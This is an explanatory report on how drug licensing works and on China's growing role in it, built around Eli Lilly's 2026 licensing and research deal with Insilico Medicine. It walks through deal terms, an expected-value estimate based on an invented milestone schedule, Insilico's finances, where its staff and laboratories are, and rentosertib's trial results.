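# China's growing role in global drug licensing, seen through the Lilly–Insilico deal

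## How drug licensing works

Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company that uses AI to design drugs, announced on March 29 that the American drugmaker Eli Lilly would pay it $115 million on signing, and up to about $2.75 billion in all, for rights to a group of experimental oral medicines and for joint research (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Insilico does its early laboratory work in China. The deal raises the question of why so many new drugs now start in Chinese laboratories and pass to companies elsewhere, and what each side gains. Deals between Chinese and foreign drug companies reached a record in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

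The usual contract in this trade is a license, in which the owner of a drug candidate keeps ownership but lets another company develop and sell the drug in return for money. A drug candidate is a molecule that a company has chosen for development but that no regulator has yet approved. The owner calls the deal out-licensing, and the buyer calls it in-licensing. Most of the terms exist because drugs take a very long time to develop and nearly all of them fail.

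### From target to approval

Suppose a fifty-person company in Suzhou wants to make a pill for an inflammatory bowel disease. Its biologists first pick a target, usually a protein whose activity seems to drive the disease. Its chemists then make and test molecules that might block the protein, discard almost all of them, and choose one as the drug candidate. In preclinical work, the company tests the candidate in the laboratory and in animals to learn whether it has the wanted effect, how the body absorbs and clears it, and at what dose it does harm. The company uses those results to file an investigational new drug application (IND), a request to a regulator for permission to start trials in people.

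In Phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so the company can find a safe dose. In Phase 2, the company tests it in a couple of hundred patients and looks for signs that it works. In Phase 3, the company compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, in trials large enough to convince a regulator. The regulator then reviews the full application and decides whether the drug can be sold.

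The table's estimates of the length, size and cost of each stage come from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024), which used American data for 2000 to 2018. The preclinical failure rate comes from the same paper. The failure rates for the stages after the IND are newer and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, an analysis of industry data for 2014 to 2023. Costs are in 2018 dollars for a single drug and exclude spending on other drugs that failed.

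| Stage | Typical length | People per trial | Cost | Share of drugs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 31 months | none | $12 million | 32% |
| Phase 1 | 28 months | 51 | $7 million | 53% |
| Phase 2 | 34 months | 235 | $21 million | 72% |
| Phase 3 | 38 months | 630 | $89 million | 45% |
| Regulator's review | 16 months | none | $3 million | 8% |

The phases overlap, so their lengths can't simply be added together. In the same estimates, Phase 2 begins about 17 months after Phase 1 starts. Even so, the trials take most of a decade. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drugmakers, put the median length of clinical development at 10 years in 2025. It was 8.9 years in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), which partly blames idle time between trials.

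Of 100 drugs that enter Phase 1, 47 go on to Phase 2, 13 to Phase 3, and about 7 reach the market. More than three-quarters of drugs passed Phase 1 in 2006–08, compared with fewer than 40% in the latest three-year group that Norstella examined. Companies now use early biological measurements to stop weak drugs sooner, which explains some but not all of the drop.

Sertkaya and colleagues found that 8.5% of drug candidates at the preclinical stage went on to win approval, and Conter and Ion (2025), using data covering three decades, found that 8.3% did. With the newer trial figures, the rate would fall to about 4.5%. Approval rates also vary widely by disease, from 17.8% for blood disorders to 4.1% for cancer in Sertkaya and colleagues' estimates.

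Large companies seem to have higher success rates. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of active ingredients that 18 large companies took into trials between 2006 and 2022 with the number of first approvals they won. The average success rate was 14.3%, and Lilly's was 11.1%. The average is higher than Norstella's figure partly because the study counts a drug as a success once it is approved for one disease. Licensing also makes the count less reliable, because a drug that changed hands appears under its new owner only if someone updated the trial registry.

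It is too early to say whether drugs designed with AI have better odds. Roland (2026) reported in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that 75% of AI-enabled programs at small companies succeeded in Phase 1, well above the rate for comparable programs without AI. In Phase 2, where most drugs fail, the two groups succeeded at the same rate. The sample was small, and too few of the drugs had been through Phase 3 to compare the groups there.

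### Why a small company sells

Phase 3 is the obstacle for the company in Suzhou. At $89 million, it costs more than twice as much as all the earlier stages together, and a company with one drug has nothing to fall back on if the trial fails. Failure is routine for the large companies in Schuhmacher and colleagues' study, which averaged 116 active ingredients in trials and about 15 approvals each over the 17 years. Large companies also rely on outsiders for much of what they sell. Of the new drugs that leading companies brought to approval in 2015–2021, 65% came from elsewhere, mostly from small biotechnology firms.

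A multinational drugmaker, a large company that develops and sells medicines in many countries, brings money and the ability to run trials at hundreds of hospitals at once. Its staff know what US, European and Japanese regulators expect in an application. It also has factories that can make a drug in large quantities and a sales force that already visits the doctors who would prescribe it. The small company could hire contract research or manufacturing companies to do some of the laboratory work, trials or production, but it would need the money to pay them.

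According to Norstella, a drug entering Phase 1 has about a 7% chance of reaching the market. The chance rises to 14% at the start of Phase 2 and about 51% at the start of Phase 3. An owner who waits to sell can therefore ask for much more, but the drug may fail in the meantime, and the owner has to pay for the trials. Insilico licensed its medicines to Lilly at the preclinical stage, when the buyer takes on nearly all of the risk.

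### The parts of a license

The territory is the set of countries where the buyer may develop and sell the drug, such as the whole world or the whole world except China. Gu, Zheng and colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, reviewed the contracts they had worked on in 2025. They report that Chinese licensors no longer routinely license worldwide rights and often keep some countries for themselves. Judging by their percentages, the sample was about 23 contracts, so it is a better guide to how lawyers draft these deals than to the industry as a whole. The field of use is the set of purposes for which the buyer may use the drug. Lilly's license from Insilico, for example, covers only certain indications, the conditions that a drug is meant to treat.

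Under an exclusive license, the owner may not grant the same rights to anyone else, and normally may not use them itself within the territory and field. Lawyers also use "exclusivity" to mean one side's promise not to work on competing drugs. Just under half of the Han Kun contracts contained such a promise, and in most of those it bound only the licensor. Large buyers tend to refuse to make this promise because they usually already have several products for the same disease.

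A licensing contract can include an upfront payment, milestone payments and royalties. The buyer owes the upfront payment for signing, whatever later happens to the drug. A milestone payment is due only if the drug reaches a specified point, such as the start of a trial, an approval or a certain level of sales. Because drugs sometimes skip a step, about 54% of the contracts with milestones required the buyer to pay for any skipped milestones once the drug reached a later one. Royalties are a percentage of sales paid to the licensor. If they are tiered, the rate changes as sales grow. About 70% of the contracts included royalties, nearly always on net sales, which exclude discounts and returns. Royalties typically run from the first sale until the patents expire or some later date.

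Licensors fear that the buyer will pay the upfront sum and then leave the drug undeveloped. About 70% of the contracts therefore required a party, usually the buyer, to work on it. A few required only "commercially reasonable efforts", a phrase open to dispute, while more than half specified steps or dates.

The buyer's protection is the right to end the deal. Nearly half of the contracts allowed a party to do so without giving a reason, and in about three-quarters of those only the buyer could. The license then normally lapses and the drug goes back to the licensor, who usually keeps the money already paid. Gu and colleagues also know of Chinese licensors who took drugs back because the buyer's trials were going too slowly. About half of the contracts let the licensor use the buyer's improvements, which it may badly need if it has to continue developing the drug alone.

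Companies sometimes return a licensed drug for reasons other than its quality. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, pooled 32 studies of drug failure going back to the 1960s and attributed about 77% of failures in trials to poor efficacy, safety problems or similar causes. The other 23% or so were commercial or strategic decisions, or cases where the company gave no reason. Several of the researchers work for groups that promote alternatives to animal testing, so they have an interest in the 77% figure being high, but even by their count companies drop a fair number of drugs because their plans changed.

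### Four kinds of contract

The simplest deal is a license to one drug. The molecule already exists, the buyer can inspect its data, and the price reflects how far the drug has progressed in development.

In a research collaboration, the buyer names a target and the seller looks for a molecule that acts on it. There may be no molecule yet when they sign the contract, so the buyer is paying for the seller's skill at finding drugs. Milestone payments can begin as soon as the seller delivers a usable candidate. The March 2026 contract combines a research collaboration with a license. Lilly gets rights to existing Insilico molecules and also chooses targets for new work.

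Unlike a drug license, a software license gives the buyer the use of a program. The buyer's own chemists use it to search for drugs, so the contract need not transfer one. Lilly and Insilico began with a software license in 2023, according to Fierce Biotech's *Lilly further embraces Insilico’s AI tech*.

A NewCo is a new company, usually outside China, that investors finance to develop a licensed Chinese drug. The Chinese owner licenses the drug to the NewCo, often in return for shares in it as well as cash. The shares may be worth far more than the milestone payments if the drug does well, but they are probably worth nothing if it fails, because a NewCo typically has only one drug. Gu and colleagues found that these contracts nearly always set deadlines for development goals, and that most require the licensor's consent before the NewCo passes the rights on to anyone else.

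### Headline value and money received

Press reports of a licensing deal usually lead with its headline value, which is the upfront payment plus every possible milestone payment, generally without royalties. This figure can be very different from what the licensor receives, as a hypothetical contract shows.

Suppose the company in Suzhou licenses its pill during preclinical work for $20 million upfront. The buyer will owe another $5 million when Phase 1 starts, $15 million when Phase 2 starts, $40 million when Phase 3 starts and $120 million on approval. It will owe a final $300 million if sales are very high. The headline value is $500 million, and the upfront payment is 4% of that, about the same share as in Lilly's contract with Insilico. The probabilities below are based on the failure rates given earlier and the assumption that one in three approved drugs sells well enough to trigger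 the final payment.

| What happens to the drug | Chance | Licensor receives in all |
|---|---|---|
| Fails before Phase 1 | 32% | $20 million |
| Fails in Phase 1 | 36% | $25 million |
| Fails in Phase 2 | 23% | $40 million |
| Fails in Phase 3 or review | 4% | $80 million |
| Wins approval, modest sales | 3% | $200 million |
| Wins approval, very high sales | 2% | $500 million |

In about nine out of ten cases, the licensor ends up with $40 million or less. The average across all outcomes is roughly $42 million, a twelfth of the headline value, and much of it comes from rare successes.

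The larger payments also come late. Sertkaya and colleagues assumed that money invested in drug development must earn 11% a year after inflation. At that rate, $120 million due in twelve years is worth about $34 million today. When one contract covers several drugs, the full headline value is paid only if every drug succeeds, and outsiders often cannot tell how the total is divided. Lilly and Insilico published no breakdown of their milestones, according to BioSpace's *Lilly Doubles Down on Insilico’s AI Medicines, Bets up to $2.75B*.

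Royalties, however, can bring the licensor more than the headline value. If the imaginary pill reached sales of $1 billion a year, a royalty of 5% on the first $500 million and 8% on the rest would bring in $65 million a year, or $520 million over eight years.

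## What Lilly and Insilico agreed in March 2026

Before the March 29 contract, Lilly already used Insilico's software, had a research agreement with the company and owned a small block of its shares. The new contract was far larger than the earlier ones, and most of its value depends on drugs that have not yet entered human trials.

### From software to shares

The 2023 software license was probably small. All of Insilico's software customers brought in $2.7 million in the first half of 2026, or 2.5% of revenue, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Insilico sells software partly to meet drugmakers that may later buy something bigger. Lin (2026) reported in *Insilico Medicine's Shares Drop After Founder Rebuts Eli Lilly Buyout Rumor* that the Lilly partnership started that way.

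In November 2025 the companies signed a research agreement that Fierce Biotech valued at $100 million. That is presumably the headline value, so Lilly would have owed only part of it on signing.

Insilico sold shares to the public the next month, and Lilly bought 1,617,500 of them at HK$24.05 each, according to Insilico Medicine's allotment results. Lilly paid about $5 million for 0.29% of the company. It was a cornerstone investor, meaning it committed to the purchase before the sale opened and agreed not to resell the shares for a set period. Schroders, Oaktree and UBS Asset Management were also cornerstone investors, and each bought three times as many shares as Lilly.

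The Financial Times described Lilly as a major investor in Insilico through an Asian venture capital arm, according to pharmaphorum's *Lilly puts up to $2.75bn into Insilico alliance* (2026). This seems to conflict with the allotment results, which classify Lilly as neither an existing shareholder nor a close associate of one. A venture fund that the filing treats as separate from Lilly could hold a larger stake, but Lilly's own stake was too small to give it much influence.

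The March deal may have been in preparation for most of this time. On its half-year results call, Insilico Medicine (2026) told investors that it usually shows a drug candidate to many possible buyers, and that about nine months pass between the first presentation and a signed contract. A buyer may have 60 to 100 people examine the data on one molecule. If Lilly took that long, the companies were discussing these drugs by mid-2025, before they signed the November agreement.

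### A license and a research program

The contract has two parts. The first gives Lilly an exclusive worldwide license to develop, manufacture and sell a group of Insilico's preclinical oral drugs. The license includes China, so Insilico kept no right to sell these drugs itself in any country. Insilico has divided rights differently in other deals. TaiGen, a Taiwanese company, bought the rights to an Insilico anemia drug for Greater China only, and Hygtia Therapeutics of Shenzhen shares the worldwide rights to a Parkinson's drug equally with Insilico.

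Insilico describes the drugs as "potentially best-in-class". A best-in-class drug works better than others that act on the same target, while a first-in-class drug is the first to act on its target. The wording suggests that Lilly mostly bought improved molecules for targets that other companies are also pursuing. That would fit Insilico's output, since by its own count 27 of its 33 drug candidates are meant to be best-in-class and the other six are first-in-class.

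It would also fit what buyers want. Insilico's founder and chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told investors that large drugmakers pay well for a new target once a Phase 2 trial has shown that it matters in patients, but are wary of it before then. A preclinical drug with a familiar target carries less risk because only the molecule is unproven.

The second part of the agreement is joint research on targets that Lilly selects. Insilico contributes Pharma.AI, its software for choosing targets and designing molecules, and Lilly contributes its knowledge of the diseases and of drug development. Insilico's chemists make and test the more promising designs, and the results go back into the software to improve the next round. Insilico used this process for an obesity drug of its own, which it chose as a candidate in 2026 after 14 months and fewer than 200 molecules. Insilico says it takes an average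 of 12 to 18 months to get from target to candidate, compared with 4.5 years by traditional methods. Both figures cover only the time before a drug reaches patients.

Andrew Adams, who runs molecule discovery at Lilly, said in Insilico Medicine's press release that Lilly wanted to explore new biological mechanisms and find promising candidates faster. The first aim probably refers to the joint research, given how Insilico describes the licensed drugs. By June, Adams also chaired Insilico's new "Longevity Board", according to Fortune (2026), so the ties between the companies went beyond the contract.

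The deal led to an antitrust review by the US Federal Trade Commission. Zhavoronkov told reporters the day after the announcement that the commission had already approved the deal.

### What the companies have not disclosed

The two-page exchange filing gives the total price but very little detail about what Lilly bought. Much of the second page is a description of Insilico and a legal warning.

| Term | Public | Not public |
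|---|---|---|
| Licensed drugs | Oral, preclinical, more than one | Number, names and targets |
| Diseases | Several therapeutic areas | Which ones |
| Joint research | Lilly selects the targets | Number of targets, length of the work, ownership of the results |
| Upfront payment | $115 million | Split between the license and the research |
| Milestone payments | Up to about $2.635 billion | Amounts, triggers and dates |
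| Royalties | Tiered | Rates and duration |

The license covers "certain indications", and neither company has explained who controls the drugs for other conditions. That could matter a good deal, because Zhavoronkov looks for targets involved in several diseases.

Insilico told investors that most of its deals pay royalties ranging from high single-digit to mid-teen percentages of sales. Lilly's rates may fall within that range, but Insilico didn't disclose the rates for individual contracts.

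The Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the deal includes a GLP-1 drug for diabetes. GLP-1 is a gut hormone that helps control blood sugar and appetite, and drugs that imitate it, including Lilly's own, are among the world's best-selling medicines. Neither company has confirmed the report. A chart of selected drugs in Insilico's interim results gives it some support, listing a GLP-1 drug designed for once-weekly dosing with an "Undisclosed Partner". But Insilico names Lilly elsewhere in the same document, so the undisclosed partner could be another company.

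### What the contract may be worth

Lilly's upfront payment of $115 million is 4.2% of the deal's $2.75 billion headline value. Insilico's other recent deals with foreign drugmakers also provide a small share of their headline value early. Servier, a French company, paid $32 million upfront in a cancer collaboration worth up to $888 million, or 3.6%. SK Biopharmaceuticals of South Korea agreed in June to pay up to $18 million in upfront and near-term payments, less than 1% of a headline value above $2.5 billion. Takeda's July agreement promised about $60 million in upfront and near-term milestone payments, out of $600 million. Lilly's upfront payment is slightly larger than the early payments from the other three companies combined, perhaps because Lilly also received existing molecules.

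The contract's expected value, meaning its average worth today after allowing for failure and delay, is:

EV = U + Σ pᵢMᵢ / (1 + r)^tᵢ

U is the upfront payment, M is a milestone payment, p is the chance that a drug reaches that milestone, and t is the number of years until Lilly would pay. Dividing by (1 + r)^t converts each payment to its present value at a yearly discount rate of r.

The real milestone schedule is private, so the one below is invented, but it adds up to the correct total of $2.635 billion, with the largest payments last. The chances, the 11% rate and the assumption that one in three approved drugs sells very well are the same as in the Suzhou example. The dates are also assumed and allow ten years from the first trial to approval.

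| Milestone | Payments for all drugs | Chance | Years after signing | Expected value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 starts | $60 million | 68% | 1 | $37 million |
| Phase 2 starts | $125 million | 32% | 3 | $29 million |
| Phase 3 starts | $250 million | 9% | 6 | $12 million |
| Approvals | $700 million | 4.5% | 11 | $10 million |
| Sales targets | $1,500 million | 1.5% | 15 | $5 million |
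| Total | $2,635 million | | | $93 million |

The Phase 3 row shows $250 million in possible payments. A preclinical drug has about a 9% chance of reaching Phase 3, so those payments are worth about $22 million on average. Discounting at 11% a year for the six-year wait reduces that to $12 million.

Adding the $115 million upfront payment gives an expected value of about $208 million, or 7.6% of the headline value. The upfront payment makes up more than half of that expected value. The sales targets account for over half of the headline value but add only $5 million to the expected value, because so few drugs would reach them and the money would take 15 years to arrive.

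If all the drugs have the same odds and Lilly's payments are spread evenly among them, the number of drugs affects the risk but not this average. With two drugs, Insilico would most likely receive little beyond the upfront payment and a few early milestones, whereas with twenty, the total would probably be closer to the average.

The next table shows how the result changes with the success rate.

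| Assumption | Chance that a drug wins approval | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Every drug fails before Phase 1 | 0% | $115 million |
| Phase 2 success rate halves, to 14% | 2.3% | $194 million |
| Rates used above | 4.5% | $208 million |
| Phase 2 success rate doubles, to 56% | 9.1% | $234 million |
| Phase 1 success rate rises to 75% | 7.2% | $241 million |
| Phase 1 success rate of 75% and no preclinical failures | 10.6% | $300 million |
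| Every drug succeeds and meets its sales targets | 100% | $930 million |

Doubling the Phase 2 success rate, which would be a major achievement, would raise the contract's value by only an eighth. Better odds early in development are worth more to Insilico because they bring in payments that are only a few years away. Even if every drug succeeded, the contract would be worth about a third of its headline value in today's money.

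The two rows with a 75% success rate in Phase 1 use the rate that the IQVIA Institute found for AI-enabled programs at small companies. The assumption of no preclinical failures comes from Zhavoronkov, who told investors that none of Insilico's candidates had failed in the last tests before human trials, where about 30% usually do. That record is good but incomplete. Insilico had 33 candidates and 13 clearances to start trials, so many of the drugs had not finished those tests. Zhavoronkov also warned investors to expect some failures.

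The invented payment schedule affects the expected value about as much as the success rate does. Moving $200 million from the sales targets to the Phase 2 starts would raise the expected value by $46 million.

The estimate also overstates the contract's value by treating every drug as if it already existed. The joint research has to produce a molecule first, which at Insilico's usual speed would delay the milestones for those drugs by a year or more. Each year of delay cuts a payment's present value by about 10%. The 11% rate excludes inflation, so inflation would lower the figure further if the contract fixes the payments in dollars.

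Insilico would also receive royalties. If a drug sold $1 billion a year for eight years after approval and Lilly paid 10% of that, Insilico would receive $800 million. Adjusted for the 1.5% chance of such a success and the long wait, this is worth about $2.5 million today for each drug in the contract. A drug that sold as well as the leading GLP-1 medicines would bring in many times more, and Insilico openly hopes for one.

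By June 30, 2026, Insilico had realized $308 million, or 2.8%, of the roughly $11 billion in headline value it had signed since 2021. That share should rise, because deals announced in 2026 make up about two-thirds of the total and have had little time to pay out.

### What Insilico had booked by June 30

Insilico reported revenue of $106.3 million for the first half of 2026, less than Lilly's upfront payment, because accounting rules let a company book a payment as revenue only as it delivers what the customer paid for. Until then, it records the money on its balance sheet as a contract liability, a debt it settles by doing the work. According to the interim results, Insilico's revenue from upfront payments depends partly on how quickly it hands over the licensed drugs.

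Insilico doesn't report revenue from Lilly separately, but its accounts help narrow down how much of the $115 million it had booked as revenue. Revenue from all customers in the United States was $95.9 million, so even if all of that came from Lilly, at least $19.1 million had not yet been booked. Contract liabilities for all customers were $29.2 million, up from $2.1 million at the end of 2025. If Lilly had paid in full, Insilico could have deferred at most $29.2 million of the payment and must have booked at least $85.8 million.

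Insilico had therefore probably recognized between $86 million and $96 million of the upfront payment by June 30, and deferred between $19 million and $29 million. This assumes that Insilico counts Lilly as an American customer and that the whole payment had come due. The second assumption is less certain, because the interim results, published in August, still describe Insilico as "eligible to receive" the $115 million, the same wording as in March. If part of the payment was due later, Insilico may have recognized less than $86 million.

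Lilly appears to have paid the full upfront amount by the end of June, when customers owed Insilico only $4.5 million. Combining revenue with the changes in unpaid bills and contract liabilities shows that customers paid Insilico about $150 million during the half-year, enough to include Lilly's upfront payment.

Because of the payment, Insilico made a profit of $35.5 million in the half-year, compared with a loss of $19.2 million a year earlier. If it booked at least $86 million from Lilly, it would have lost about $50 million without the deal. In the whole of 2025, its revenue was $56 million and it spent about $81 million on research.

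Insilico's accumulated losses grew by about $352 million in 2025, much more than those figures imply. Most of the increase was probably an accounting effect of the stock market listing, when investors' preferred shares turned into ordinary shares and Insilico had to revalue them at the market price.

One large upfront payment does not ensure that Insilico will stay profitable. Zhavoronkov declined to forecast revenue or profit because both depend on when the company signs its next license. Insilico would rather hold off on licensing some drugs, including a painkiller, until they are worth more. Lilly's $115 million would cover about 14 months of Insilico's research and development at the spending rate of early 2026.

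### The share price and the drugs since March

Insilico's shares rose 13.7% on Friday, March 27, two days before the announcement, and closed at HK$57.20, according to RTTNews (2026). On Monday, they climbed by as much as 15%, Bloomberg's *Insilico Shares Surge on AI Drug Development Deal with Eli Lilly* (2026) reported.

The shares lost most of that gain by Monday's close, which was about HK$58.70 (calculated from Tuesday's fall), only 2.6% above Friday's. On Tuesday they fell 4.6% to HK$56, after Zhavoronkov denied a rumor that Lilly would buy the whole company. Two trading days after the announcement, the shares were worth slightly less than before it.

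It is hard to tell how much of this reflected investors' view of the contract. Some may have expected a deal on the Friday, others were evidently betting on a takeover, and Insilico also published its 2025 results alongside the announcement. Still, investors didn't value the contract at anything close to $2.75 billion. Insilico had about 570 million shares, so at HK$56 the entire company was worth about $4.1 billion.

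There has been little news of the drugs themselves. Insilico Medicine's interim results listed progress with several other partners up to mid-August. One of them, Stemline Therapeutics, had given a licensed cancer drug to its first patient, which triggered a milestone payment. Insilico reported no milestone from Lilly. This is not a bad sign for preclinical drugs less than five months after signing, and the first payment may not come until one of them enters a Phase 1 trial.

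## How Insilico divides its work between countries

Zhavoronkov says Insilico builds its AI in Canada and the Middle East and does its preclinical work in China. A report in the Chinese press places the company's core research in Shanghai. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a drug program needs both software and laboratories, and Insilico's main laboratories are in Shanghai. Nearly two-thirds of its staff work in China, though some of its research is now done in the United Arab Emirates.

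### From a target to the first trial

Pharma.AI is a set of programs for different stages of research. A new project can start with PandaOmics, which ranks possible targets. It looks for genes that behave differently in diseased tissue and adds other evidence, such as genetic studies, patents and safety data. According to InSilico Medicine's *Interim Report 2026* (2026), PandaOmics now covers more than 1,400 datasets that record gene activity in single cells, which helps scientists see which types of cell a target is active in. It also scores targets on how easily a drug could act on them and on their commercial prospects.

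A related model, TargetPro, recovered 71.6% of known clinical targets in a test reported in InSilico Medicine's *Annual Report 2025*. That was two to three times the rate for public tools such as Open Targets. The model can evidently identify proteins that drug developers already take seriously. The test is weaker evidence about new targets, because only patient trials can establish whether they matter.

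Once scientists have chosen a target, they use Chemistry42 to design molecules for it. Generative models propose chemical structures that might fit the protein. Other programs then estimate how tightly each molecule would bind, how the body would absorb and break it down, and whether it would also affect other proteins. Another part of Chemistry42 works backward from a proposed molecule to the reactions a chemist would need to make it. Chemists can therefore discard many weak or impractical designs before anyone makes them.

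Contract companies do much of the laboratory work on the remaining designs. They make and test the compounds and carry out the animal safety studies, while Insilico's scientists plan and supervise the research. By the end of 2025, Insilico was working with more than 40 contract research and manufacturing companies. It also runs an automated laboratory called Life Star, where its scientists check whether a target affects a disease and look for biological signs that a drug is working.

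The table follows a typical program. The last column is mostly an inference from the order of the work.

| Step | Who does it | Where | What may cross a border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Insilico's AI and biology staff | Canada and the Middle East, if Zhavoronkov's account of the AI work applies | Gene and disease data |
| Designing molecules | Insilico's AI and chemistry staff | Probably the same places and China | Designs, sent as files |
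| Making and testing molecules | Contract companies and Insilico's laboratories | Mostly China | Test results |
| Animal safety studies | Contract companies | Probably mostly China | Reports for regulators |
| First trials in people | Hospitals and contract companies | China, Australia and the United States | The drug itself and trial data |

If the AI developers work abroad, the company sends designs to China as files and gets test results back the same way. The developers use those results to improve the software, so the teams abroad and in China can't work separately for long. Physical materials probably move between countries much less until trials begin. Insilico says it obtains the necessary approvals and files the required documents with regulators before sending trial data across a border.

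Insilico's trials are spread across China, Australia and the United States. Garutadustat, a pill for inflammatory bowel disease, went through Phase 1 in Australia and China, then entered Phase 2a (a small, early Phase 2 trial) in China. Two cancer drugs are in Phase 1 trials that cover China and the United States. The Parkinson's drug that Insilico shares with Hygtia entered Phase 1 in Australia in June 2026, and Chinese regulators cleared it for trials the following month.

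### Where the people and money are

At the end of 2025, Insilico had 317 employees and consultants, of whom 202 worked in China and 115 elsewhere, according to InSilico Medicine. The company normally uses "China" to mean the mainland, so the second group probably includes staff in Hong Kong and Taiwan as well as in Canada, the Emirates and the United States. By June 2026 the total had grown to 333.

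These figures don't separate software developers from chemists. Most of the staff could be on the mainland even if all of the AI developers work outside China, as Zhavoronkov's account suggests.

The company's legal structure gives some idea of when it entered each place.

| Place | First subsidiary there | Role |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2014 | The group's original parent company, in Delaware |
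| Taiwan | 2018 | Office |
| Hong Kong | January 2019 | Main Hong Kong office, in the Science Park |
| Shanghai | June 2019 | Laboratories and biology team |
| Suzhou | 2021 | Mainland subsidiary |
| Canada | June 2022 | AI development, by Zhavoronkov's account |
| United Arab Emirates | July 2022 | AI development and, more recently, drug discovery |
| Yixing, near Shanghai | 2024 | Mainland subsidiary |

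Insilico set up its Canadian and Emirati subsidiaries three years after it began work on its best-known drug. Some employees may have worked there earlier, but Zhavoronkov's description probably fits the company better today than it would have in 2019.

Good evidence suggests that Shanghai is important to Insilico. In August 2025 Insilico moved its automated laboratory there and combined it with an existing team that did biology experiments by hand. Shareholders must write to the board at an address in the city's Pudong district. China Daily (2025) described Insilico as having operations in mainland China and offices in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Abu Dhabi, the United States and Canada.

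At least some of the AI also seems to run in China. Pharma.AI has passed a level 3 assessment under China's national cybersecurity scheme, which covers computer systems operated in the country. The assessment means that the AI and the Chinese business aren't fully separate. It doesn't contradict Zhavoronkov's account of where developers write the software, because Insilico has 181 software subscribers and may need a Chinese version to serve those in China.

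Insilico's work in the Emirates now includes drug discovery as well as software. In April 2026 Insilico chose a cancer drug, ISM0387, as a candidate and described it as the first one discovered and developed there. The company already had 28 candidates by late March, so those must all have come mainly from elsewhere.

Insilico breaks down its research spending by type rather than by country. Of the roughly $81 million it spent in 2025, $47.1 million went to contractors and $26.3 million to staff pay. Excluding the expense of shares and options given to researchers, contractors received about 60% of the total in both 2025 and the first half of 2026. With that expense included, their share fell from 58% to 50%, because Insilico gave its researchers far more shares and options in 2026. The fall is therefore weak evidence that Insilico had started to do more of the work itself.

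Much of the money Insilico pays contractors probably stays in China. Of the 220 suppliers it added in 2025, 144 were in mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan. This count is only a rough guide, because it includes suppliers of all kinds and leaves out those Insilico already used. A single large trial contract can also cost more than dozens of small orders.

Insilico says it moved its automated laboratory to Shanghai to make its work more efficient, replace some early-stage contract research and save money. In June 2025, it signed an agreement with United Arab Emirates University to train and employ local scientists and carry out joint research.

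Other reasons for the division are inferences. Feng Ren, co-chief executive with Zhavoronkov and head of science, used to run chemistry and biology at Medicilon, a contract research company in Shanghai. The head of finance came from WuXi AppTec, a much larger Chinese contractor. Managers with that experience would know which Chinese laboratories to hire and what to pay them. Keeping AI development outside China may also reassure American customers and reduce the company's exposure to restrictions on technology and data, though some exposure will remain while the laboratories are in China.

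### Rentosertib as an example

Insilico's most advanced drug, rentosertib, is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. "Idiopathic" means the cause is unknown.

Insilico began the project in 2019. Its software picked out TNIK, an enzyme that helps control several signals that lead cells to form scar tissue. Scientists had already studied TNIK in cancer, but blocking it in lung fibrosis was a new idea. Insilico then used its generative chemistry software to design molecules that would block TNIK. By the company's account, its chemists made fewer than 80 before they found the one that became rentosertib. Insilico took about 18 months to get from choosing the target to choosing the drug candidate.

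Healthy volunteers in Australia, New Zealand and China took the drug first. The Phase 2a trial took place entirely in China, with 71 patients. Researchers randomly assigned 17 of them to a placebo and 18 to each of three doses: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient was taking.

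The trial mainly tested safety. About 83% of patients on 60 mg once a day had at least one adverse event, meaning any medical problem during treatment, compared with 71% on the placebo. The groups were so small that this gap amounts to only two or three patients. Liver problems and diarrhea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after the deepest possible breath. It normally falls as the disease progresses. Insilico Medicine reported that it rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in those taking the placebo.

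That result is promising, because existing drugs slow the loss of lung capacity but don't usually reverse it. It is also very uncertain. The published 95% confidence interval, the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a gain of 11 ml to 186 ml for the 60 mg group, and from a loss of 116 ml to a gain of 76 ml for the placebo group.

The difference between the groups is more important, and it was about 119 ml in rentosertib's favor. A rough calculation from the two published ranges gives an interval of about −10 ml to +250 ml for that difference. Since the interval includes zero, chance could explain the whole effect, although a real benefit seems more likely than not.

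The trial had other limits. Lung capacity was a secondary measure, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. Testing three doses also raised the odds that at least one would look better than the placebo by chance. All the patients were in China, so regulators elsewhere may want data from their own populations before approving the drug.

China's drug regulator gave rentosertib breakthrough therapy status in May 2025, which is meant to speed up development of promising drugs for serious diseases. Insilico planned to start Phase 3 in China in the first half of 2026 but started it in July. A trial can be described as started once preparations have begun, and in its August report the company still expected to enroll the first patient later in the year.

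Insilico's American program is on hold. The company made its US application for trials of the oral drug inactive, citing a change in its research strategy. By June 30, it had spent none of the HK$494 million (about $63 million) it had set aside for later-stage American trials, though it still expects to keep the money for that purpose. It had spent HK$8.7 million of the HK$390 million set aside for the equivalent Chinese trials.

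For now, rentosertib depends heavily on China, where regulators also cleared an inhaled version for trials in April 2026.

### How fast is 12 to 18 months?

Insilico's average of 12 to 18 months from target to candidate would be at least three years faster than the 4.5 years it gives for traditional methods. The 4.5-year figure comes from Frost & Sullivan, a market research firm that Insilico hired to write an industry report for its stock market listing. InSilico Medicine's *Application Proof*, a draft listing document from May 2025, compares that figure with the time from discovering TNIK to the first human trial, which it gives as 18 months. Insilico's later annual and interim reports compare it with the time from target to candidate instead. The time to a first human trial is longer, because a company has to complete months of safety studies between choosing a candidate and giving it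 to people.

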